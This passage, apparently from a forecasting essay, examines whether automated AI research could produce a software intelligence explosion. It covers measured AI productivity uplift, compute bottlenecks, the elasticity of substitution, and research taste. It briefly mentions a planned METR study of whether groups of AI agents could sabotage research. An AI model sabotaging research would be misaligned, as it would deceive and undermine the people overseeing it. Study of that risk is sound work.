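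The assumption that AI helps only with coding pushes the estimate down instead. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) that by September 2026 Anthropic credited Claude with leading about a quarter of its AI research and development. This is weak evidence that AI helps with more than coding, because the projects Claude leads could consist mostly of code.

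Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, that would make progress about 1.7 times faster. An uplift from 1.5 to 3 seems defensible on this evidence, and Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how much of the new code its researchers use.

### When people misjudge their own speed

Staff polls could check Kwa's estimate if people knew how much AI helps them. The standard reason to doubt that they do is an experiment with earlier, weaker tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on the large open-source projects they maintained for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Because the list came first, the developers couldn't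 appear more productive by splitting tasks up or writing longer code.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor that fewer than half of them had used before. They also knew their projects very well and had to meet strict standards, which left the AI less room to help. The gap between how fast they felt they worked and their measured speed is still relevant to polls like Anthropic's.

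METR (2026) tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, starting in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the benefit and are very weak evidence of its size.

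It may help to ask people separately about speed and value, as METR (2026) did in a survey of 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard ten times faster than she could by hand, but if the dashboard hardly matters to her project, her work hasn't become ten times more valuable. The median respondent reported working 3 times faster. The median increase in value was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

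Even those answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who know the earlier trial well, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample was not very representative, since only about 2% of the people emailed replied. Still, a threefold increase in speed and an increase in value of at most twofold make it easier to see how Anthropic's staff could report a fourfold gain while Kwa estimates 2.5.

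None of these studies measured finished research. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) came closer, with a trial that gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists free access to Claude Code. Six months after getting access, they had begun 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not posted or submitted more papers. This would be expected if coding were no longer the constraint, but six months is also a short time to finish a paper. The free access lasted only two months, and the control group could use AI too. 35% of the control group used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those with free access, so the trial compares slightly different amounts of AI help. A longer follow-up might find more papers.

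### Two days with imaginary agents

Real agents still make mistakes and need supervision, so current evidence can't fully show what would slow research if they didn't. Kwa (2026) described a game METR played to find out. A manager and two researchers spent two hours pretending to have agents with a time horizon of about 200 hours. Such agents would succeed half the time at well-specified tasks that take a skilled person 200 hours, and 80% of the time at tasks that take 40. Everyone else in the imagined world still had the AI of February 2026, whose horizon was about 12 hours.

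The players kept their real jobs and priorities. They filled in a spreadsheet with what they and their agents did in each hour of two simulated days, and Kwa decided how well the agents had handled tasks without a clear measure of success. Most players estimated that they got 3 to 5 times as much done as they would have with the agents of February 2026. Kwa gives this estimate little weight because the players may have been optimistic. If the lower figure is accurate, a horizon 17 times longer tripled output, so output grows roughly as the horizon to the power of 0.39. Another tenfold increase in the horizon would then multiply output by about 2.5.

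He found the reasons for the limit more interesting. The agents carried out ideas almost as soon as anyone had them, so the players spent their time reading results or, on the hardest tasks, checking the agents' work. By the second day, Rush was kept busy just understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. Trying three ideas at once made more sense than picking the best, but the projects then became hard to track. At night the agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work if someone had a suitable job ready, such as improving a well-defined score.

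The players also faced delays that had nothing to do with their attention. Cunningham was soon waiting for new runs to start and for other people's comments. Kwa sketched a future METR paper on whether groups of AI agents could sabotage research. It would take about 42 days from start to finish but need only about 8 hours of agent work. Outside contractors would spend 6 days checking the tasks. Getting access to an unreleased model and fine-tuning some public ones would each take 10 days, and the AI company would then spend 14 days reviewing the findings. Some of these steps would overlap. The agents would set up the software in 3 hours, a job that Kwa thinks would have taken at least two weeks in 2024. Abundant coding labour would therefore shorten the project from about eight weeks to six.

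Much of that waiting is specific to METR, which studies other companies' models and lets those companies read its findings before publication. An AI company already has access to its own model, but it still has to wait for training runs. Kwa expects training runs, human feedback and data collection to take up most of a project's time once coding is nearly instant. Researchers can still get more done by working on several projects at once, until switching between them slows them down too much. After that, he expects them to spend their spare time making each project slightly better.

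Cunningham thought that agents could also reduce the waiting. An agent could predict what a particular colleague would say about a draft, or how a survey would turn out, so the researcher could revise the work several times before asking anyone. Kwa suggests starting long experiments before anyone knows whether the project will need them. This saves time, but it uses chips on experiments that turn out to be unnecessary.

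## Can more thinking replace more experiments?

A company in a software-driven explosion has no extra chips, so it can't keep starting experiments that may prove unnecessary. Sceptics argue that the lack of extra chips soon limits every other use of extra labour too. Davidson doubts that this limit would matter early on, but he considers the sceptics' argument the best objection to an explosion.

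The objection starts from the fact that machine learning is empirical. Researchers can't reliably predict whether a change to a training method will help, so they have to test it. Testing means training models, which takes chips, and the number of chips is fixed. With plenty of labour, a company can keep all its chips in use and prevent bugs from ruining runs. After that, extra workers, however clever, only lengthen the queue for chips.

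Research also could not continue at the high speed it had reached, because the same number of experiments per month yields fewer improvements as ideas get harder to find.

How soon extra labour stops helping depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Researchers at Epoch AI borrowed an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing and concluded that an explosion would end before software had improved tenfold. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson reports that estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's speed, if labour and compute start with equal weight. For AI research, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts anything below 30. He argues that AI researchers can learn from small experiments and gain from optimising each step of their work, whereas a washing-machine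 factory would learn little from building tiny washing machines and gain little from optimising each step. He admits that this is a judgement and that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

### Getting more from the same chips

Researchers could run smaller experiments. The compute for one large experiment could instead run a thousand that each use a thousandth as much, and abundant labour could design and analyse them all. This only helps if the results still hold for large models, and whether they do is the main point in dispute.

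Researchers could also save compute by using research taste to choose better experiments and by stopping failing runs sooner. Sceptics reply that there is only so much waste to remove. If researchers now learn nothing from nine in ten experiments, cutting those would make research ten times faster, but a company can do that only once. The gains from having better ideas have no such obvious limit.

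More efficient software challenges the objection more directly. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments then grows along with labour, rather than staying fixed as the objection assumes. Sceptics reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that these grow along with the largest training run. Better software makes both more capable by the same factor, so a company can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. Some efficiency gains are also small. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code on a chip already achieves half of its possible efficiency, perfecting the code can only double its efficiency.

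Davidson replies that if the near-frontier argument were right, software progress would have slowed over the past decade. Training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress didn't slow. This history is weaker evidence against the argument if the growing runs themselves produced much of the measured progress, and there is now some evidence that they did.

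Finally, researchers could turn to work that needs less compute, such as building better scaffolding or having models produce their own training data. Davidson argues that the usual production function assumes research is limited by its weakest link, whereas a company needs only one approach that works. But companies are already pursuing the low-compute approaches. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter expects them to have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom training environments by the time AI automates research, which would leave fewer easy gains.

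Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. The exact value within that range matters more as labour grows. In his model, a thousand times more labour makes progress 10 times faster if σ is 0.83 and 32 times faster if it is 1. With a hundred thousand times more labour, progress is 20 and 316 times faster, respectively. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

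### When would labour be enough?

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. Their model is the Jones equation with research effort split into two inputs:

growth rate of S = a × F(K, L)^λ ÷ S^β

Here S is software efficiency, K is research compute, L is labour, and F is the CES function, in which compute has the weight γ (gamma). Once AI can replace human researchers,

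L = H + S × I ÷ c

where H is the number of human researchers, I is the compute available for running AI, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needed at the start. As software improves, L grows and K does not. Whether growth then keeps accelerating depends on σ.

| Elasticity σ | Condition for an explosion | In terms of r = λ ÷ β |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas must get easier to find |
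| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β | r above 1 ÷ (1 − γ) |
| Above 1 | λ > β | r above 1 |

If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. Growth can then accelerate without end only if each improvement makes the next one easier. In that case a fixed staff of humans would also have produced an explosion, so Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible.

If σ is exactly 1, more labour always helps, but the weight on compute reduces labour's effect. With a weight of two thirds, r has to exceed 3 for an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill applied this threefold penalty, and their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall well short. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute so well that the penalty disappears, and the same estimates are high enough.

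These conditions are about growth that accelerates forever, which makes the threshold at σ = 1 look sharper than it is. With σ at 0.9 and equal weights, growth cannot accelerate forever, but research could still become 512 times faster.

### Two estimates from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of people and compute that gets its research done. Then

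ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(w ÷ p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of computing. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company uses σ% more compute per person. The researchers could therefore read σ off the way companies responded as computing got cheaper.

The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from company accounts where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Computing prices came from chip rental rates and guesses about which chips each company was using. The analysis also assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025.

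With raw compute as the input, σ came out at 2.58, which makes labour an excellent substitute. They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run:

E = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor x measures how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still learn what they need. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, x is 1,000. This time the estimate of the elasticity σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

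The answers differ because raw compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a thousandfold. An experiment of a fixed size then costs a tenth as much as before, but one that uses 1% of the compute of the largest run costs a hundred times as much. Suppose also that a company shifts its research budget from people towards chips. If the relevant input is raw compute, the company spent more on an input that got cheaper, as it would if compute could easily replace people. If the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, it spent more on an input that got more expensive, as it would if it couldn't do without them. Real companies did shift their spending towards compute, so the result depends on which input is used.

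Whitfill and Wu also rely heavily on one figure from The Information, a technology news site, which reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They had no such figure for the other companies and years, so they multiplied every estimate of training compute by one third. The exact fraction doesn't matter as long as it stayed constant. This helps, because another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, puts experiments at 90% of research and development compute, or nine times as much as final training runs. The gap suggests that the two sources separate research from training very differently.

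If the fraction changed over time, both values of σ could be wrong, but the near-frontier estimate is more vulnerable. That estimate defines the number of experiments as research compute divided by training compute, so assuming a constant fraction gives every company the same number of experiments in every year. The data then can't show how companies respond when they can run more or fewer experiments. The estimate rests mostly on how headcount moved with prices and the size of training runs, and the headcounts include people in operations and product jobs. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

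They also reran both estimates with different data and assumptions.

| Variation | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

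Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, which is fair for the near-frontier column. In the raw-compute column, however, a different way of calculating compute prices moves σ from far above 1 to slightly below it, and the conditions for an explosion change at σ = 1.

Whitfill and Wu give one reason to distrust the raw-compute version. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed σ, but it changed σ enormously. The large change is less surprising, though, because the assumed fraction makes research compute a fixed multiple of training compute, so the calculation partly used a number to explain itself. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The study's main contribution is to show that knowing how large an experiment has to be would settle the matter.

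### Do small experiments predict large ones?

In Whitfill and Wu's model, a constant x makes no difference. But if AI researchers become steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, x rises, and the same chips can run a growing number of useful experiments.

If experiments can stay at a fixed level of capability, each doubling of software efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run. Research effort then doubles for any value of σ, so an explosion again requires only that r is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed because nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow along with the largest models.

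Small tests probably miss important things. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate (Josephson, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, 2025).

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the training efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without well-known inventions of the period. Together, these inventions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The total gain was still below 100-fold after they added published estimates for better data and other changes they couldn't test.

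Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved faster with scale than the LSTM, an older design. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that switching to an early form of the Transformer cut compute 352-fold. Dividing the training budget better between larger models and more text saved another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain they could reconstruct.

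Small experiments can mislead when their results are applied at larger scales. In 2020, researchers used relatively small models to derive a rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data. Within the range they tested, the rule did almost as well as the one that replaced it in 2022, but at larger scales it wasted more and more compute. Researchers later attributed the error partly to the size of the models in the original tests.

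In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho cites a similar complaint from Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Paino described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ho adds that other ideas work only at larger scale. Training models to reason step by step would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2, so a researcher who tested the idea on that model might have dropped it.

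The Gundlach experiments also give some support to the other side. Their models were tiny, but a series of runs at different sizes still showed the Transformer's advantage growing with scale. A single small run would have shown little of that advantage. A company with unlimited labour could run such a series for every promising idea. The main changes to the Transformer since 2017 also helped by about the same factor at every size tested, so a small test would have been enough to judge them.

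It is less clear how far such a series can be trusted. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 arithmetic operations, but the conclusions concern models trained with about 10^22, a hundred thousand times more. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two big changes still explain most of the gain if the difference in scaling is 25% larger or smaller than they measured, but they did not check the prediction with a large run. They also already knew which design had won, whereas a researcher with a hundred new ideas would have to pick out the next Transformer from equally noisy curves.

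The answer may also depend on where progress comes from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with every combination of seven training recipes and seven public text collections, each representing a year from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could test this kind of improvement simply by training on different text and measuring the result. But these models were small too, each trained with at most 10^19 operations. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

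They also think the new recipes were valuable mainly for making larger runs possible, for example by stopping training from becoming unstable. Researchers may need large runs to discover such problems. But a company with a fixed stock of chips would have less need to solve them, because its largest run would stop growing. It would also no longer have to predict what happens at scales nobody has tried.

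### Two kinds of compute bottleneck

Limited compute can slow software progress in two ways. Researchers may need large experiments to find out whether an idea works, or an idea may bring large savings only when a company scales up its training. Better prediction from small tests would help with the first problem but not the second.

Ho thinks that models of an explosion have neglected the second. If the Transformer's advantage grew because companies kept using more compute, then part of the apparent return on research came from buying more chips. Historical estimates of r are then too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. This also weakens Davidson's argument based on the past decade, since bigger training runs could have kept measured efficiency rising even while near-frontier experiments became scarcer.

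Ho also makes a correction that raises r. The older estimates assumed that software efficiency triples every year, but his best guess is closer to tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Faster progress from the same research effort means a higher r. On balance, though, he now considers an explosion less likely than he used to. He gives about a 15% chance to software improving 100,000-fold within a year, which is within Davidson's range of 10% to 40%.

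Ho's second bottleneck could be weak. New ideas might bring large savings even if training runs stay at today's scale. He doubts that such ideas are easy to find, since people would probably have found them already, but he can't rule out that a much larger and cleverer workforce would find them.

### If the supply of chips keeps growing

Companies will go on buying chips, but steady growth in compute doesn't make an explosion more likely than the fixed-chip models imply. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and software efficiency. Steady growth in training compute therefore raises that rate by a constant amount but doesn't make it keep rising.

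More chips help if experiments are the bottleneck. If labour is so abundant that only compute limits research, the Jones equation implies that software efficiency eventually grows at r times the growth rate of research compute. For example, if r is 1.2 and research compute triples every year, software efficiency improves about 3.7-fold a year for as long as the tripling continues. Growth in compute therefore prevents the fizzle that sceptics predict, but it produces steady progress rather than an explosion.

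Progress would accelerate if compute growth sped up, for instance because better AI earned more money, which paid for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include such loops in their models and expect them to be slower than the software loop.

### What trials inside companies could settle

Prices, staff and the size of training runs all changed together, so their effects are hard to separate in historical data. A company could separate them by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing what they achieve. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Whitfill and Wu plan their own randomised trials.

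We could learn little about σ from small changes in labour or compute. The table shows what the CES function predicts for a team if labour and compute start with equal weight.

| Elasticity σ | Twice the labour | A tenth of the compute | A hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times faster | 5.5 times slower | 50 times slower |
| 0.83 | 1.40 times faster | 3.6 times slower | 17 times slower |
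| 1 | 1.41 times faster | 3.2 times slower | 10 times slower |
| 2.58 | 1.47 times faster | 2.2 times slower | 2.8 times slower |

No trial or survey could measure research output precisely enough to tell 1.33 from 1.41, so doubling an input can show which input is scarcer today, but not whether there is a ceiling. Large cuts in compute distinguish the two cases much better, and they cost little to run because they free up chips. Ho and Whitfill have suggested assigning researchers random compute budgets for a similar purpose. Varying the number of AI agents a thousandfold would also produce extreme ratios of labour to compute.

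The result would depend on how the company scored the teams. A team with a hundredth of the compute might find many improvements that work in its own small models but fail in large ones. To count only real progress, the company would have to test each team's best ideas in a large training run. Ho and Whitfill note that testing ideas at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it. The trial would also have to last long enough for teams to develop methods suited to their budgets. Otherwise the comparison would be unfair to them, as it was to SlowCorp.

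## What research taste is, and how much it could matter

Suppose a company gives two teams the same chips and coding agents, and after six months one team has made twice as much progress as the other. Luck may explain part of the gap, but research taste probably explains much of the rest.

Research taste consists of choosing a question worth the next month of work, designing a small test that could answer it, and interpreting the result. In *TasteVal*, for example, the strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied from run to run. They later ignored any single-run gain smaller than this variation, so they didn't build on noise.

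Definitions of research taste differ. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, describe it as how fast someone learns from experiments, which covers design and interpretation. Their later *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* adds setting research directions. *You can't skip exploration* uses a narrower definition. It splits research output into running more experiments, getting more general insight from each one, and choosing more informative ones, and it links taste only to the choosing. The wider definition is more useful for forecasting, because a researcher who misreads a well-chosen experiment gains little from it.

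### Telling taste from other skills

A sample task from *TasteVal* shows the difference between taste and coding. The researcher has to select 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, and each language counts equally towards the score. The pool has 1.5 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher needs taste to decide whether to repeat the Zulu pages, and how often. The researcher then describes the decision to a coding agent, which turns it into a file the training program can read. An automatic monitor rejects any description that would leave such decisions to the agent. Three quarters of the rejections human experts received were for being too vague.

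Having many ideas is different from judging them well. Suppose the true values of ideas follow a bell curve, and a researcher's estimates correlate with those values at ρ. If she runs the idea she rates highest, it will on average beat a typical idea by ρ × m standard deviations, where m is 1.54 for 10 ideas and 2.51 for 100. With 100 ideas and a ρ of 0.3, she gains 0.75 standard deviations, while a colleague with 10 ideas and a ρ of 0.8 gains 1.23.

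Large numbers of researchers might still improve judgement, because they can put more thought into each choice. In a rough breakdown of what automated researchers would add, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the improvement in taste from having more researchers would speed up research by a factor of 2 to 8, and the improvement from having better ones by a factor of 1.5 to 5. They thought the breakdown's total was too high and relied on other methods.

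General intelligence isn't enough for good taste. A brilliant physicist who has never trained a language model may reason better than most AI researchers and still pick worse experiments, because she doesn't know which small effects tend to vanish in larger models. Some of what she lacks is knowledge rather than taste. Someone who remembers that a colleague tried the same idea last year can avoid a wasted run without any special judgement. To isolate taste, we would have to give two researchers the same records and compare their choices. *TasteVal* partly does this. Its tasks are new, so published solutions don't transfer easily, and its experts were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours on the relevant literature before they started.

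AI could acquire research taste sooner if taste is mostly knowledge. In their 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first AI to surpass the best human coders would already match the best researchers, or come very close. They suggest this could happen if great engineers and great scientists share the same general habits and differ mainly in what they know. They gave a 30% chance that closing the gap would require new science, for instance because researchers have to learn from far fewer examples than coders do.

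### Hard cases

Some people choose good research directions but can't say why. Africa (2026), in *Taste = saying things that are obvious*, describes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who says his suggestions seem obvious to him. On more than a few projects, Africa didn't want to pursue a direction that later turned out to be the important one. If we judge taste by results, Irving has it whether or not he can explain it, but colleagues who can't check his reasons have to rely on his record.

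Luck makes it hard to judge a researcher's taste from her track record. A good researcher whose experiments succeed 30% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing in all of her next three, while someone with a 10% success rate has a 27% chance of at least one success in three. Because good choices can fail, taste has to mean either how sensible a decision was on the evidence available beforehand, or how well someone's decisions turn out on average. Averages are informative for small experiments, since a researcher may run hundreds of them. But she may choose only a few frontier-scale runs in her career, which is too few to show whether she was good or lucky.

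The final score alone also doesn't distinguish taste from brute force. Suppose a researcher finds a better training setting in two runs, and a program finds the same setting in two hundred. *TasteVal* defines taste by comparing the compute needed to reach the same score, so if all the runs are the same size, the researcher has a hundred times the program's taste. If the program's runs were tiny and used less compute in total than the researcher's two, whoever chose to search that way had the better taste.

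### Why forecasters treat taste as a multiplier

Forecasters usually divide research progress into two factors:

progress = number of experiments × average progress per experiment

More coding labour and chips let a company run more experiments, and better research taste helps it make more progress from each one. If the company learns three times as much from every experiment, it advances three times as fast, however long the experiments take to build and run.

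Kokotajlo and Lifland use this argument against a simple reading of Amdahl's law. They imagine that coding takes half of researchers' time, and that an AI is superb at choosing experiments but can't help with coding. Speeding up the other half of the work could at most double the number of experiments. But the AI could more than double progress, because every hour of coding would go into a better experiment. They therefore expect better taste to keep helping after faster coding no longer does, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* names taste as the likely main driver of any software intelligence explosion.

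The multiplication is a simplification that assumes better experiments are no slower or more expensive, although the best idea may need the largest run. It also assumes that taste helps by the same factor whether a company runs ten experiments a year or ten thousand. But a company with enough chips to test every plausible idea would gain little from choosing well. Taste should matter most when compute is scarce, as it would be in a software-driven explosion.

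Forecasters also need to be clear about what taste multiplies. *TasteVal* measures time saved on a single chip and equates doubling taste with doubling the compute available for experiments. It warns, however, that more time and more chips are not interchangeable. A longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, whereas extra chips only allow more experiments in each round.

A tenfold taste multiplier would make research ten times faster if it cut the time for every project to a tenth, but might less than double the speed if it were worth only as much as ten times the compute. The latter estimate comes from two informal polls that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite. The polls asked researchers how much faster they would progress with ten times the compute. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times among 185 people on Twitter, and 1.18 times among six AI safety researchers.

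### The best of T experiments

The more experiments differ in value, the more there is to gain from choosing them well. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a simulation of this that Lifland built in early 2024. It starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with an expected gain in software efficiency and separate times for design, programming, running and analysis. The simulation draws these numbers from lognormal distributions, so most are modest and a few are very large.

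A team with taste T draws T experiments at random and runs the one with the most expected gain per hour of staff time, so a team with a T of 1 chooses its experiments at random.

This captures only part of taste. The teams always know which of their T experiments is best. Analysis takes time but never goes wrong, and no result suggests a new experiment. The rule for choosing also ignores how long an experiment runs. The notes describe this as a flaw, and it matters a great deal if chips are the scarce input. Every team has the same taste, since Lifland left varying it for later.

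Even so, the model clearly shows how much taste could matter. The table gives the average value of the best of T experiments under three assumptions about how values are spread. An average experiment has a value of 1.

| Experiments compared (T) | Evenly spread from 0 to 2 | Exponential | Pareto, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
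| 1,000 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 28 |

If no experiment can be worth more than twice the average, choosing the best of ten captures most of the possible benefit. If values follow an exponential distribution, the best of T experiments is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/T times the average, so each tenfold increase in T adds about 2.3 times the value of an average experiment. The Pareto distribution has a heavier tail, in which an experiment ten times as valuable is only a hundred times rarer, so the value of the best of T grows roughly with the square root of T. Lifland's lognormals have a heavier tail than the exponential and a lighter one than the Pareto.

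The exponential and Pareto columns are almost the same at T = 10, because ten draws seldom include one of the rare great ideas. They differ by a factor of nearly four at T = 1,000. So we can't learn how much superhuman taste would be worth by watching researchers who choose among a handful of options.

The compute that taste saves also depends on whether the gains from different ideas add up. If ten ideas are rival ways of doing the same thing, only the best one counts. A blind team has to run all ten to find it, while a team with a T of 10 needs only one run. If the gains can be combined, the blind team gets ten times the average gain from its ten runs, while the team with a T of 10 gets 2.9 times the average gain from one run. Taste is then equivalent to 2.9 times as much compute, instead of 10 times.

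### How far apart are human researchers?

Forecasts of superhuman taste start from the gap between ordinary and outstanding people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary companies, one where everyone was as good as the company's best person and one where everyone was as good as its median person. The median of eight answers was that research would go 6.25 times faster at the first company. Choosing better experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 for the overall gap before they saw the answers.

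These figures are weak evidence. Eight friends are a small, unrepresentative sample, and they were estimating something nobody has observed. They may have been thinking of famous successes, which partly reflect luck. The salary differences that Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite don't measure taste alone, because companies also pay top researchers for coding, leadership and knowledge of past experiments.

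*TasteVal* did observe people at work, and found large differences among the 24 experts it recruited. It can't replace the survey, though. Only a few people attempted each task, so one person's advantage could come from luck or from knowing the subject better. Its baseline is also the best attempt on each task rather than the work of a typical researcher.

The AI Futures Model later put the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times the median, and assumed that taste follows a lognormal distribution. Each standard deviation of skill then multiplies taste by about 1.5. Extending this pattern beyond the best humans is guesswork.

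Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that research taste can go far beyond the human range. They think median researchers at frontier companies already have at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and they see no sign of a limit near the top of the human range. They speculate that if there were a thousand Earths, or a million, someone on them would have perhaps ten times the taste of today's best human. For AI at the limits of intelligence, they guess that better choice of experiments alone could be worth a factor of 1,000 or more.

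Their later assumption that taste is lognormally distributed gives smaller numbers. If the best of a thousand researchers has 3.7 times the median taste, the best of a million has about 7.5 times the median, only about twice as much as the best of a thousand. The best of a billion has 3.4 times as much as the best of a thousand. A thousand Earths would yield a tenfold improvement only if human taste had a much heavier tail.

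In the selection model, how much taste can improve research also depends on how the value of ideas is distributed. If the median researcher picks ideas at random and the best researcher's experiments are worth 3.25 times as much, the best researcher is choosing the best of 13 or 14 ideas, whether values are exponential or Pareto. Kokotajlo and Lifland's "superintelligent AI researcher" is two further factors of 3.25 ahead of the best researcher, so its experiments would be worth about 34 times the average. With Pareto values, it would have to find the best of about 1,500 ideas. With exponential values, it would have to find the best of about 450 trillion, so in practice no idea that good would exist.

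An AI doesn't have to sift through ideas one at a time, since understanding a problem can lead straight to a good idea. But even a perfect judge of experiments can't choose one better than the best available.

### Taste or only optimisation?

Pfau and Hadfield-Menell objected in October 2026 that taste defined by scores is only metric optimisation. The objection clearly has some force against *TasteVal*, where someone else has already chosen the problem and the measure of success, and the researcher only has to raise a number efficiently. At the frontier, deciding what to measure can be the hard part, and a score from a small model can mislead researchers, as it might have done with training models to reason.

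The benchmark's creators concede much of this. They call what they measure "experimental" taste, which leaves out the choice of problems, and they list the fast, clean scores among the reasons their results may overstate AI's abilities. To test how much the score matters, they withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress on four tasks, and told two AI systems only that a hidden score existed. The taste multipliers fell to 49% and 40% of their usual values, although with four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The systems mostly responded by building their own tests. This suggests that a clean score helps a lot but some of the measured skill remains without one. It doesn't answer the objection about choosing problems, because the systems were still given the problem.

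Human experts' work on these tasks also showed little sign of deep originality. An AI reviewer with web access judged that 20% of their final submissions tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published components, and 8% changed the structure of a component. It found none that used a component new to the literature. Either a good deal of ordinary AI research is optimisation of this kind, or the tasks gave the experts no reason to try anything else. For forecasting, whether we call this skill taste matters less than how much real progress comes from such work. Companies also pursue measurable goals, such as training a model to the same standard with less compute, and an AI that is good at this would speed them up.

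Other ways of grading taste avoid fixed scores but have their own problems. *TastyBench* used the rate at which papers gather citations, which its creators suspect is a flawed proxy. Citations may also reward fashionable topics. Anthropic's *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) instead used 92 pairs of safety research proposals to test whether AI systems prefer the same ones as experienced researchers. Experts often disagree about proposals, so *TASTE* looked for cases where they agree. This makes the answers more reliable but leaves out the researcher who is right when most colleagues are wrong, as Irving sometimes was with Africa.

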